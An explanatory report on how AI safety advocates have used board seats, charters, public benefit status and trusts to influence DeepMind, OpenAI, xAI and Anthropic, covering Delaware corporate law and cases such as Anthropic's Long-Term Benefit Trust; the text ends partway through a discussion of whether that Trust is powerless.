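# How AI safety advocates have used board seats, charters and corporate structures to influence AI companies

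## How a company is controlled and where outsiders can press

Safety advocates are people and groups, inside or outside AI companies, who press those companies to reduce the risk of severe harm from advanced AI. Since 2014 some of them have used ordinary means of corporate control: board seats, founding documents, special classes of shares, safety committees, and petitions to the officials who supervise charities. Most of these efforts have involved DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude).

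Other groups oppose or press the companies from outside. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a US nonprofit, works through the courts and public advocacy. Working from inside is appealing because a director can vote on a decision before the company acts, while a litigant or campaigner often learns of it afterwards. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) records a further reason given by Anthropic, which is that AI is advancing faster than the laws and social norms that restrain other hazardous industries.

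### Directors, shareholders and the charter

Delaware law governs OpenAI and Anthropic, as it does most American companies that raise venture capital. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, the shareholders elect a board of directors, and the board runs the company. Open Casebook, an online law textbook, explains that shareholders have no right to manage the business themselves. The board sets long-term strategy and hires and fires the executives, according to *The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language guide to its corporate law. Some major transactions also need the shareholders' consent.

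Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a majority of directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present can make a decision, unless the company's own documents set a different number. On a board of six, four directors can therefore hold a meeting, and three of those four can dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders with a majority of the voting shares can usually remove any director, with or without a reason.

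In a young private company, the people with votes are mostly founders and investors. The law firm Foley & Lardner describes the usual startup board as the founders, representatives of the largest investors, and eventually one or two independent directors. Investors insist on seats because their money is at risk. An advocate who hasn't invested normally gets no seat unless someone inside the company wants them there or the company's governing documents provide for one.

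Directors owe fiduciary duties of loyalty and care. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the corporation and its shareholders, not for private gain. Care means gathering the material information and reading it critically before deciding. Delaware courts enforce the duty of care only in cases of gross negligence, and a company's charter can free directors from paying damages even then. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision that careful directors made in good faith, even if it turns out badly, provided most of them had no conflict of interest.

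That deference gives a board room to be cautious. Directors who delay a product because an accident could ruin the company are making a business judgment, and a court will probably leave it alone. Their position weakens if they say openly that they are giving up shareholders' returns to protect strangers, because, according to the State of Delaware's guide, directors are still supposed to seek the lawful and ethical course that produces the best outcome for shareholders.

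A company can change much of this in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state, also called its charter. (The OpenAI Charter is a published statement of principles, not a charter in this sense.) The Delaware Code allows a charter to move the board's powers to other people. A charter can also let the holders of one class of shares elect one or more directors, and can give those directors more votes than their colleagues. Only the class that elected a director can remove that director without cause. A share can therefore carry the right to choose directors without any claim on profits. Anthropic used such a class for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

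Charters can be rewritten, though. According to JD Supra's *Delaware Implements Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law*, an amendment generally needs the approval of the board, a majority of the voting power, and a majority of any class that has the right to vote separately. A safety provision in a charter therefore lasts as long as its supporters hold enough votes to block its removal.

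### An ordinary company, a charity that owns a business, and a public benefit corporation

Alphabet, the parent of Google and DeepMind, is an ordinary company. Its directors answer to shareholders, who can vote them out or sue them. Outsiders could not enforce a statement that the company exists to benefit humanity.

A nonprofit corporation has directors but no shareholders. Many charities have no voting members either, and their sitting directors choose their own successors. Delaware holds nonprofit directors to much the same standards of care and loyalty as business directors, but the directors of a charity owe their duties to its purposes, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*.

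The attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, is responsible for enforcing those purposes. In a business, shareholders hold directors to their duties because they lose money when directors misbehave. But a charity's beneficiaries may be a whole city or, in OpenAI's case, all of humanity, and none of them has a distinct enough stake to sue. *Amoral Drift* notes that typically only a charity's directors and the attorney general can sue over a breach of its directors' duties. Everyone else can only ask the attorney general to act. In April 2025, legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees did so in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), addressed to the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. Fortune (2025) reported that petitioners wanted the two officials to protect OpenAI's charitable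 purpose and block its planned restructuring.

When a charity owns or controls a business, the charity's board has authority over the company. OpenAI adopted this arrangement in 2019, when the nonprofit created a subsidiary that could take investors' money and capped their returns at 100 times what they put in. The law firm Foley & Lardner doubted that directors could lawfully favour the interests of "all of humanity" to the exclusion of the subsidiary's investors and employees. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter suggests that they could, because the directors' duty runs to the charity's purposes. The contracts support the chapter's reading, since the partnership agreement for one subsidiary put the charitable purpose ahead of profits and OpenAI advised investors to think of their money as something like a donation. Foundation-controlled firms are fairly common in Europe, and research reviewed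 in the chapter finds them reasonably profitable, though scholars disagree about how well the arrangement lasts.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit it will promote. Anthropic is a PBC, and OpenAI's business, which its nonprofit controls, became one in October 2025. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the benefit named in the charter, but it doesn't specify how much weight each should get.

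The enforcement provisions considerably weaken the balancing duty. The company's stated public benefit does not give directors a duty to any member of the public. An informed director with no conflict of interest satisfies the balancing duty unless the decision is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only shareholders who own, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares may sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a company listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less. The company must report to its shareholders on its public benefit every two years, but it doesn't have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

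In a private PBC worth $100 billion, a plaintiff would need shares worth $2 billion. If the same company were listed, $2 million, or one fifty-thousandth of the stock, would be enough. Listing therefore lets many more investors sue, including advocates who pool their holdings. They would still have to overcome the courts' deference to directors, and most shareholders have little reason to sue over a decision that is unsafe but profitable.

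Scholars doubt that the PBC form constrains anyone. *Amoral Drift* found very little public litigation over corporate purpose and reports the view that PBCs are nearly redundant, because the business judgment rule already protects directors of ordinary corporations who consider interests besides shareholders'. The better argument for the form is that it lets directors who are already inclined to be careful put safety ahead of returns, and say so, without exposing themselves to a claim of disloyalty. It does very little to make an unwilling board do the same.

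Delaware also made it easier to stop being a PBC in 2020, when it lowered the vote needed to convert to a conventional company from two-thirds of the outstanding shares to a majority, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Amendments to Delaware's General Corporation Law* (2020). A company can still set a higher threshold in its charter, as Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status as Welcoming* (2020) points out. The old rule had put off some companies, which feared that investors would see it as an obstacle to selling.

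### How xAI dropped its public benefit status

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, shows that being a benefit corporation secures little when nothing else supports it. Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. Peterson, in *Musk’s xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal*, described xAI as following OpenAI and Anthropic in choosing an unusual corporate structure.

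On paper, Nevada's rules are stricter than Delaware's. The Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations* chapter requires a company to produce an annual report that includes an assessment against a third party's standard, and to post the report on its website if it has one. Ending benefit corporation status takes two-thirds of the votes in every class of shares, including classes that otherwise have no vote. But only the company, its directors, holders of 2% of a class of shares, holders of 5% of a parent company, and anyone authorised by the company's own documents may sue. Fan and Nguyen describe Musk as xAI's sole director.

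In May 2024 xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation, according to state records that MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* described the following year. Musk was then suing OpenAI, which he accused of betraying its nonprofit mission. The change drew so little notice that Fan and Nguyen's article, published in spring 2025, still called xAI a benefit corporation.

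xAI, with its one director, is an extreme case and doesn't show what will happen to every PBC. But its two-thirds vote requirement, a higher threshold than Delaware's, made no difference because the shareholders who could have kept the status evidently let it go. Neither the public nor any employee without enough stock had standing to object. According to Mint's *Elon Musk is dissolving his AI company. What that means*, Musk said in May 2026 that xAI would dissolve into the rocket company SpaceX.

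### Formal and practical power

Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compared Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic and concluded that all three resolve conflicts in favour of financial interest, whatever their legal form. Building AI takes enormous amounts of capital, and a company that must keep raising money has to keep its funders satisfied. If that is right, an advocate can learn only part of what a board can do by reading the charter.

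A company's legal documents determine who has the formal power to make a decision, but that person may lack the practical power to carry it out if staff, investors or partners resist. Foley & Lardner's lawyers tell clients not to confuse the two, a lesson they drew from OpenAI. Its board had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023, but he was back within days.

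Practical power in an AI company comes mainly from skilled staff, investors and the partners that supply computing. Staff can leave, and competitors will hire them at once. Investors can withhold money or attach conditions to it. In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the funding into debt unless the company converted to a more conventional for-profit form, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*. Computing partners can cut off supply. Altman once told an interviewer that if Microsoft did so, OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed".

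*Amoral Drift* builds a theory on these facts. Its title is a phrase the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use for the way market pressure erodes a company's social commitments. They had in mind pressure from shareholders and takeovers, which OpenAI and Anthropic designed their structures to resist by shielding directors from shareholders. But this does not protect the board from pressure by engineers and suppliers. A startup cannot pay scarce engineers and suppliers entirely in cash, so it pays them partly in equity. They then want the company's value to rise as much as any shareholder does, and unlike a shareholder they can cripple the company by walking away.

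The chapter describes its account of OpenAI's crisis as speculation. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter against the board. Money may have motivated many of them, but in the letter they complained about the directors' competence. Staff have also used this kind of leverage to restrain a company. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute recounts how Google workers leaked information about Project Maven, a US Defense Department project for classifying drone video, and then signed an open letter against it. Google's managers gave up the project.

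### The levers

Safety advocates have used six levers, separately and together.

- A board seat brings a vote, access to the company's information and a say in who runs it. The other directors can outvote its holder.
- A founding document can fix a purpose or reserve a decision for particular people. Its strength depends on who can amend it and who can sue over it.
- A power to elect directors lets its holder change the board over time. It does not allow the holder to overrule the board on a single decision, such as the release of a model.
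- A committee with a veto can stop one kind of decision. Delaware lets a board give a committee nearly all of its own authority, but a board that creates a committee can ordinarily disband it, so an outside guarantee helps. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has one, as Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, explains: an agreement with California's attorney general confirms that it can halt a release.
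- A submission to an authority, whether an attorney general, a regulator or a court, is open to people with no shares and no seat. The official may decline to act, or may settle for less than the petitioners asked.
- Collective action by staff, through open letters, threats to resign or refusal to work on a project, needs no legal right at all. It does need a large share of the staff to agree, and in November 2023 they agreed on bringing Altman back.

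## 2014 to 2022: conditions on a sale, a grant for a board seat, and a charter

Early attempts to influence AI companies relied on goodwill. DeepMind's founders asked for conditions when they sold the company to Google. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker worried about AI, took a seat on OpenAI's board when it gave OpenAI a grant. OpenAI published a charter that promised to help a safer rival. Advocates and companies were mostly on friendly terms, and the weaknesses in these arrangements mattered only when the two sides wanted different things.

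### DeepMind's conditions

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical program that could perform the full range of human intellectual tasks. Google bought the company in January 2014 for a reported $500 million to $600 million. Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, reported that Google had beaten Facebook to the deal and was setting up an ethics board. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* said that the sale reportedly depended on Google agreeing to the board, but that it was unclear what that meant.

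The founders negotiated other conditions besides a board. Hassabis has said that the acquisition agreement ruled out military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology, according to an essay in Transformer by a researcher who left the company in 2026. In 2019, Hodson's article *DeepMind and Google*, in The Economist's magazine 1843, revealed another contract, an unpublished Ethics and Safety Review Agreement that the two companies signed before the sale. Senior London barristers had drafted it. It put any AGI that DeepMind might create under the control of a panel called the Ethics Board, which reportedly included all three founders.

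On paper, the agreement was a large concession by Google. But the account rests on anonymous sources, and DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement. Its terms also depended on a technology that didn't exist, since the Ethics Board would take control only after someone had decided that DeepMind had built AGI.

Outsiders could see almost nothing of the board's work. The Guardian asked for information about the board several times over three years and got one answer on the record. In January 2016 Hassabis said the board had convened and was making good progress, but it was internal and its discussions were confidential. DeepMind would not say who sat on it. Confidentiality may have helped the founders speak frankly to Google, but it also meant that nobody outside could tell whether Google was keeping its word, or embarrass the company if it wasn't.

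DeepMind's health division was an early test of how much protection such arrangements offered. Suleyman set it up in February 2016 to build software for British hospitals. Because the work used patients' records, he appointed an Independent Review Panel of prominent outsiders. One of them, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017, worried that the panel was only for show. People familiar with the episode told Hodson that Suleyman had scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, thought it was a more radical form of oversight than Bracken acknowledged, because members had no duty of confidentiality and could speak freely.

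In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb DeepMind's health division. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had written in 2016 that patient data would never be linked with Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind said that contracts would move to Google only with the hospitals' consent. Huppert's panel could criticise the change publicly but had no vote on it.

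The founders were meanwhile trying to get DeepMind its own legal structure. Among other ideas, they proposed a form that nonprofits use, arguing that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. After years of talks, Hassabis told staff in April 2021 that the talks were over, according to the Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

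Google could refuse the founders' request to give up part of what it had bought because it was now DeepMind's sole shareholder. Before the sale, Hassabis could have walked away, because DeepMind had cash, a plan to pay for research by designing games, and interest from Facebook. The founders also couldn't offer to have DeepMind fund itself. It lost £282 million in 2017, when it spent £200 million on staff and billed other Alphabet companies £54 million.

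Google's ownership of DeepMind also weakened the 2014 contracts. A contract protects someone who is able and willing to sue over it, and after the sale Google controlled both companies that had signed the review agreement. The founders may have kept some rights as sellers. To enforce them, they would have had to sue their employer, and one of Hodson's sources said that Alphabet had delayed by two years the date when they could leave with their full payment from the sale.

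The leverage of DeepMind's founders came mostly from their researchers, many of whom felt more loyalty to Hassabis than to Google. Google did not want to lose them to Facebook or Apple. Hodson found in 2019 that Google had not interfered much with DeepMind's research, so this loyalty probably gave the founders several years of day-to-day independence, but it did not persuade Google to give up legal control.

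The ban on military work also failed to keep Google out of military contracts. Nolan (2026) reported that in spring 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". That spring, DeepMind's British staff began a campaign to form a union. The researcher who wrote in Transformer had spent months trying to stop the deal and resigned once Google signed it.

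### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

Open Philanthropy was a San Francisco grantmaker associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. In March 2017 it announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, spread evenly over three years. OpenAI was then a nonprofit laboratory just over a year old. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee the laboratory's work on safety and governance.

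OpenAI had originally asked about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy offered general support and a partnership, and it mainly wanted the partnership. Its grant page (Open Philanthropy, 2017) says it believed a few industrial laboratories would be essential to reducing the risks of AI, namely those that were openly trying to build transformative AI (AI with enormous effects on society), were advancing the state of the art, and employed top researchers. It thought such laboratories could give safety researchers somewhere to work and make safety research respectable, and would also help to shape policy if transformative AI seemed close.

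Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. OpenAI was nearby, and its leaders seemed to share Open Philanthropy's concern about risk. At its launch, OpenAI had stressed distributing AI as widely as possible, while Open Philanthropy thought it might turn out to be safer to keep some breakthroughs secure. By 2017, Open Philanthropy knew of no clear remaining disagreement, though it expected new ones.

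Open Philanthropy justified the size of the grant separately, because it was much larger than its other grants in the field. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would quite likely have far more influence over events than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. Planning ten or more years ahead was very hard, so Open Philanthropy preferred being able to react to events over betting on one line of research. It was willing to spend a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. OpenAI also had other funders, so the grant would not make it too dependent on one donor.

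Most of this explains why OpenAI might matter, and much less of it explains how a board seat would change what OpenAI did. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), serious analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research. Open Philanthropy said it would ask afterwards whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities or to its own thinking. It planned informal reviews each year and a deeper one if it considered renewal.

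The page also disclosed close personal and professional relationships. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were OpenAI researchers, technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky's housemates. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties could well have helped Open Philanthropy get a hearing at OpenAI. They also bore on the decision, because Open Philanthropy based its view of which laboratories mattered largely on its technical advisers' opinions, and at least two of those advisers worked at one of the laboratories it chose. It had also consulted other AI laboratories and safety organisations.

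The published terms did not require OpenAI to keep the seat. The grant page lists no minimum length of service, no right for Open Philanthropy to name a successor, and no remedy if the other directors removed Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy could withhold its next payment or decline to renew the grant, but that threat became much weaker in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion. In March 2019, Karnofsky was one of eight directors, three of whom were OpenAI executives.

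Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021 because of a potential conflict of interest. His wife, Daniela Amodei, had left OpenAI with her brother and others to start Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board the same year. Some observers supposed that Karnofsky had recommended her, which would have kept the seat with a sympathetic director, but no published agreement gave Open Philanthropy a right to it. Toner and another outside director, Tasha McCauley, voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023.

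People still disagree about whether the grant did any good. Its defenders say that Karnofsky kept safety and governance on the board's agenda and got OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. Some have said that the seat led to real improvements that confidentiality agreements prevent anyone from describing, so outsiders can't check the claim. Critics reply that $30 million and the backing of a well-known safety funder helped a company that went on to speed up the race to build AI.

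Whether the grant sped OpenAI up depends on what OpenAI would have done without it. One defender, who had reviewed the correspondence and talked to Karnofsky, thought OpenAI would have raised outside investment sooner. On this view, the grant may even have delayed OpenAI's move toward commercial work. Critics answer that investors pay for impressive results, and that extra money pays for more attempts to get them before the next round of fundraising.

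A critic illustrated the disagreement with an invented example in which each large experiment costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of a breakthrough. A $30 million grant would give a laboratory with no other money about a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough. It would raise the chance only from about 95% to 96% at a laboratory that already had $300 million. OpenAI's founding donors had pledged up to $1 billion, which favours the defenders, although a pledge is worth less than cash and real experiments are not independent of one another.

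The argument about credibility is harder to settle, because nobody can say how many researchers Open Philanthropy's board seat drew to OpenAI, or how many critics it kept quiet. Open Philanthropy had listed greater legitimacy for safety research among the benefits it expected. The partnership quite possibly made both safety research and OpenAI more respectable.

### The Charter's promise

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and said that its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It said its "primary fiduciary duty" was to humanity. It also promised, very unusually for a technology organisation, that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with the project and start assisting it.

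The purpose was to prevent a race in which rivals skimp on safety because each fears another will finish first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but it suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

If a rival laboratory had announced in 2019 that it would probably build AGI by 2021, OpenAI would have had to judge whether the forecast was sound, whether the rival shared its values and took enough care over safety, and whether OpenAI was further behind. The Charter gave no outside body a say in these judgments. Even if OpenAI's leaders had answered yes to each question, they would still have had to negotiate an agreement with the rival, which might not have wanted their help.

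The condition about values is especially easy to escape, because people who found an AI laboratory out of distrust for the existing ones are unlikely to decide later that a competitor is safer. If two laboratories made this promise but distrusted each other, both could keep competing without breaking it. The Charter also gives OpenAI a reason to keep competing, since another of its principles is that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any effect on how AGI turns out.

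The promise still gave staff and directors a published standard to appeal to. OpenAI's leaders expressed the same idea elsewhere. Not For Private Gain quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, saying that the goal was for AGI to go well for the world, not for OpenAI to be the one to build it.

### The capped-profit company

Within a year OpenAI had decided that it needed billions of dollars for computing and staff, more than donations would provide. On March 11, 2019, it announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company that took over most of its roughly 100 employees (OpenAI, 2019). Karnofsky was on the nonprofit's board at the time.

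The company was a limited partnership, in which limited partners put in money and share the profits while a general partner runs the business. OpenAI's investors and employees were limited partners. The general partner was a company that the nonprofit wholly owned, so the nonprofit's board could control the business even if the nonprofit didn't own most of it. The general partner also managed another subsidiary, OpenAI LLC, in which Microsoft later took a stake. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) infers from tax filings that the nonprofit's interest in OpenAI LLC was 50% or less.

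Several rules were meant to keep financial interests from influencing the board. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time. Those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including any about payouts. A purple box at the top of the investors' paperwork stated that the mission and the Charter's principles came before profit.

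The cap was high. First-round investors could collect up to 100 times their stake, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment, before the surplus went to the nonprofit. TechCrunch reported the complaint that the profits were limited "in name only". OpenAI replied, in effect, that AGI would be worth so much that most of the value would still go to the nonprofit, and that it expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* also described the cap as a safeguard, because limiting investors' returns gives them less reason to risk a catastrophic release in pursuit of profit.

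That argument holds only once investors are near the cap. Until then they gain from each extra dollar of profit, as in any other company, and OpenAI needed to keep them interested. OpenAI had also reserved the right to update the structure as the world changed, and it later altered the rules so that the cap would rise over time. The cap mainly determined who would own an enormous fortune if one ever appeared, and it had little effect on safety decisions in the meantime.

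The ranking of mission over profit had more effect. OpenAI said in 2019 that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if investors got nothing, and the agreements its investors signed would have made it very hard for them to sue over such a decision. A board that wanted to keep the Charter's promise could therefore have done so, but the agreements gave nobody outside the company a way to force it to.

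A lawsuit to compel OpenAI to assist a rival would also have been difficult because an attorney general could enforce the purpose in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not the Charter. As Aprill and colleagues quote it, that purpose was to research, develop and distribute AI technology that would benefit the public, and to seek to make the technology open source "when applicable". It does not mention standing aside for a rival. A lawyer could offer the Charter as evidence of what benefiting the public meant to OpenAI, but would then have to persuade a court that continuing the research breached the directors' duties.

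Aprill and colleagues also considered who could sue if the board abandoned its charitable purpose. Delaware's attorney general clearly could. California's might be able to protect charitable assets in that state, but only Delaware had authority over the board's composition and other internal affairs. Directors who had lost their seats might be able to sue their former colleagues, though Delaware law reserves such suits for a charity's members, who are often but not always its directors. In rare cases, a Delaware court could let someone else sue. The Internal Revenue Service would mostly check that OpenAI still had some valid charitable purpose. Aprill and colleagues called Delaware "remarkably hands-off" in regulating nonprofits, and they doubted that state and federal regulators had the budgets to challenge a company of OpenAI's size.

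No one brought such a case over the promise to assist a rival, and OpenAI never announced that the condition had been met. The principles it published in April 2026 leave out the idea of stepping aside, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

### Jaan Tallinn's investments

Some advocates tried to gain influence by investing. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made a fortune from Skype, became convinced around 2009 that AI could threaten humanity's existence. He later invested more than $100 million in over 100 startups, many of them in AI. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he told Semafor in April 2023 (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*).

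Tallinn was an early backer of DeepMind and sat on its board, but his stake of about 1% was too small to outvote the other investors. Peter Thiel, a much larger early investor, had said in 2009 that his greatest fear about the future was that superhuman AI would take too long to arrive. The sale to Google ended whatever influence Tallinn's stake gave him.

In 2021 Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. He did not take a board seat himself, but argued for Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy to have one, because he wanted someone he trusted to represent his worries. Tallinn was already ambivalent about the investment, since it supported a laboratory that cared about safety but also added a competitor to the race.

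A safety-minded investor can displace careless ones only if the company wants a fixed amount of money and turns other investors away once it has it. If the company takes all the capital it can get, the safety-minded investor's money just helps it grow. AI laboratories became much more like companies of this second kind as their computing bills rose. An investor may still get a hearing, or a sympathetic director on the board, but founders who can easily raise money elsewhere don't have to listen.

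By 2023 Tallinn thought the strategy had failed. The Future of Life Institute, which he had co-founded, had organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and he was disappointed that Anthropic and other laboratories he had funded did not sign it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn still considered Anthropic by far the most safety-conscious laboratory he had seen, and said it had held back its chatbot, Claude, to deal with safety concerns. But he was no longer sure that anyone should be building such powerful systems, and he wanted governments to limit the computing power companies could use to train them.

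## 2021 to 2025: Anthropic designs a trust that elects directors

The paperwork for the funding round that Tallinn led in 2021 provided for a Long-Term Benefit Committee, which was due to start choosing some of Anthropic's directors in 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic's leaders searched for suitable members and had lawyers look for weaknesses in the design. The committee became the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic described publicly in September 2023.

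All seven of Anthropic's co-founders had worked at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had written most of the OpenAI Charter, according to TIME. Their time at OpenAI made them want a different structure, so they created a class of shares for an outside body to hold. This went against the usual advice of venture capitalists, who tell founders to experiment with the product and leave the company's structure alone.

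### Why the founders wanted more than a public benefit corporation

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation. Its 2021 certificate of incorporation committed it to developing AI responsibly for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Later versions changed this to humanity's long-term benefit (Willison 2026). But Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME that the public benefit form gave the board only "a flexibility, not a mandate".

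Anthropic explained the gap in terms of externalities, the costs and benefits of a transaction for people who didn't agree to it. Customers and suppliers can bargain with an AI company over price and terms, but members of the public have no contract with the company and can't negotiate compensation for the risks they bear. Shareholders can protect their own interests by replacing directors, so a director who delays a profitable model for the public's sake may lose their seat.

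Founders with enough votes can protect a cautious director, but only for as long as they want to. They may sell their shares, leave, or change their minds, as Musk did about xAI's benefit status. Anthropic addressed this by giving a growing share of its board seats to people who had no financial stake in the company.

Israel said the founders had in mind decisions such as when to release a model. A company earns more by getting the best model to market early, but its safety researchers become more confident in a model the longer they test it. Anthropic did not expect the Trust to interfere in everyday commercial decisions, where it thought safety and profit usually went together. It expected the Trust to ensure, for example, that the company's leaders had reason to check future models for catastrophic risks even if a rival might release one first. The Trust could therefore run smoothly for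 years before anyone learned whether it would work in such a conflict.

### The shares and the trustees

When its Series C funding round closed in 2023, Anthropic amended its certificate to create the Class T shares. Only the Trust holds these shares, which let it elect and remove some of the directors. Anthropic also created a board seat for investors in Series C and later rounds to fill.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three of the company's outside lawyers, explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the Trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and finally three. The certificate set the last step for May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. By May 2024 the company had passed its fundraising milestones, and the Trust was due to control two seats that July and three in November.

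Anthropic said the delay would give it time to correct mistakes in an untested structure. It also said that young companies work best with few people to consult, and that checks on management become more important as a company's effects on society grow.

The Trust is a purpose trust, an unusual legal form allowed in Delaware that has a goal instead of beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees misbehave. The Trust's goal is the same as Anthropic's, and its trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company balances profit against its mission and the interests of people it affects.

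Because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries, someone else needs the right to enforce it. The Trust Agreement gives that right to Anthropic and to groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. It seems unlikely that anyone would sue trustees for being too lenient, because the company and its investors would have little reason to and the public has no right to.

There were to be five voting trustees, none with a financial stake in Anthropic. The company's board chose the first five after a year-long search:

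- Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair
- Kanika Bahl, head of Evidence Action, a development charity
- Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation
- Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who had advised Open Philanthropy and worked at OpenAI
- Zach Robinson, interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity linked to effective altruism

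Trustees serve one-year terms. The sitting trustees elect their successors but must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Morley and his co-authors said that the short terms would make trustees re-evaluate one another often. But a trustee who opposes the company also needs colleagues' support again within a year.

The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. The company can refuse for reasons such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding a clearly unreasonable expense. It must also give the Trust advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business.

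Anthropic later gave the Trust a role in its safety policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which quotes the relevant passages, scored the company 75% for having oversight bodies besides its board. If the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide to release a model, they must tell the board and the Trust before going ahead. Anthropic also consults the Trust on changes to the policy. Neither provision gives the Trust a veto, so trustees who objected to a release would have to persuade the directors, or replace the ones they had elected and hope that the new ones acted in time.

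Anthropic called the arrangement an experiment and said it wasn't ready to recommend it to others. It therefore wanted a way to fix the Trust that opponents could not easily use to destroy it. Morley and his co-authors described three routes. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the board could also agree on one, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of directors, presumably because the trustees might then be making agreements with their own appointees. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe" and said the required majority would rise as the Trust gained power.

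### The charge that the Trust might be powerless

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked Israel whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He said it couldn't, partly because directors elected by the Trust still owe fiduciary duties to shareholders. TIME concluded that these directors probably could not do anything as drastic as OpenAI's directors had done.

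That conclusion seems too strong. Directors of ordinary Delaware companies owe the same duties and sometimes dismiss chief executives. The more serious threat to a cautious board was that shareholders might take away the power of the trust that elected it.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote AI Lab Watch, a site that followed AI companies' safety practices, published *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* on May 27, 2024. He argued that Anthropic often cited the Trust as evidence that it would put safety above profit, but had never shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

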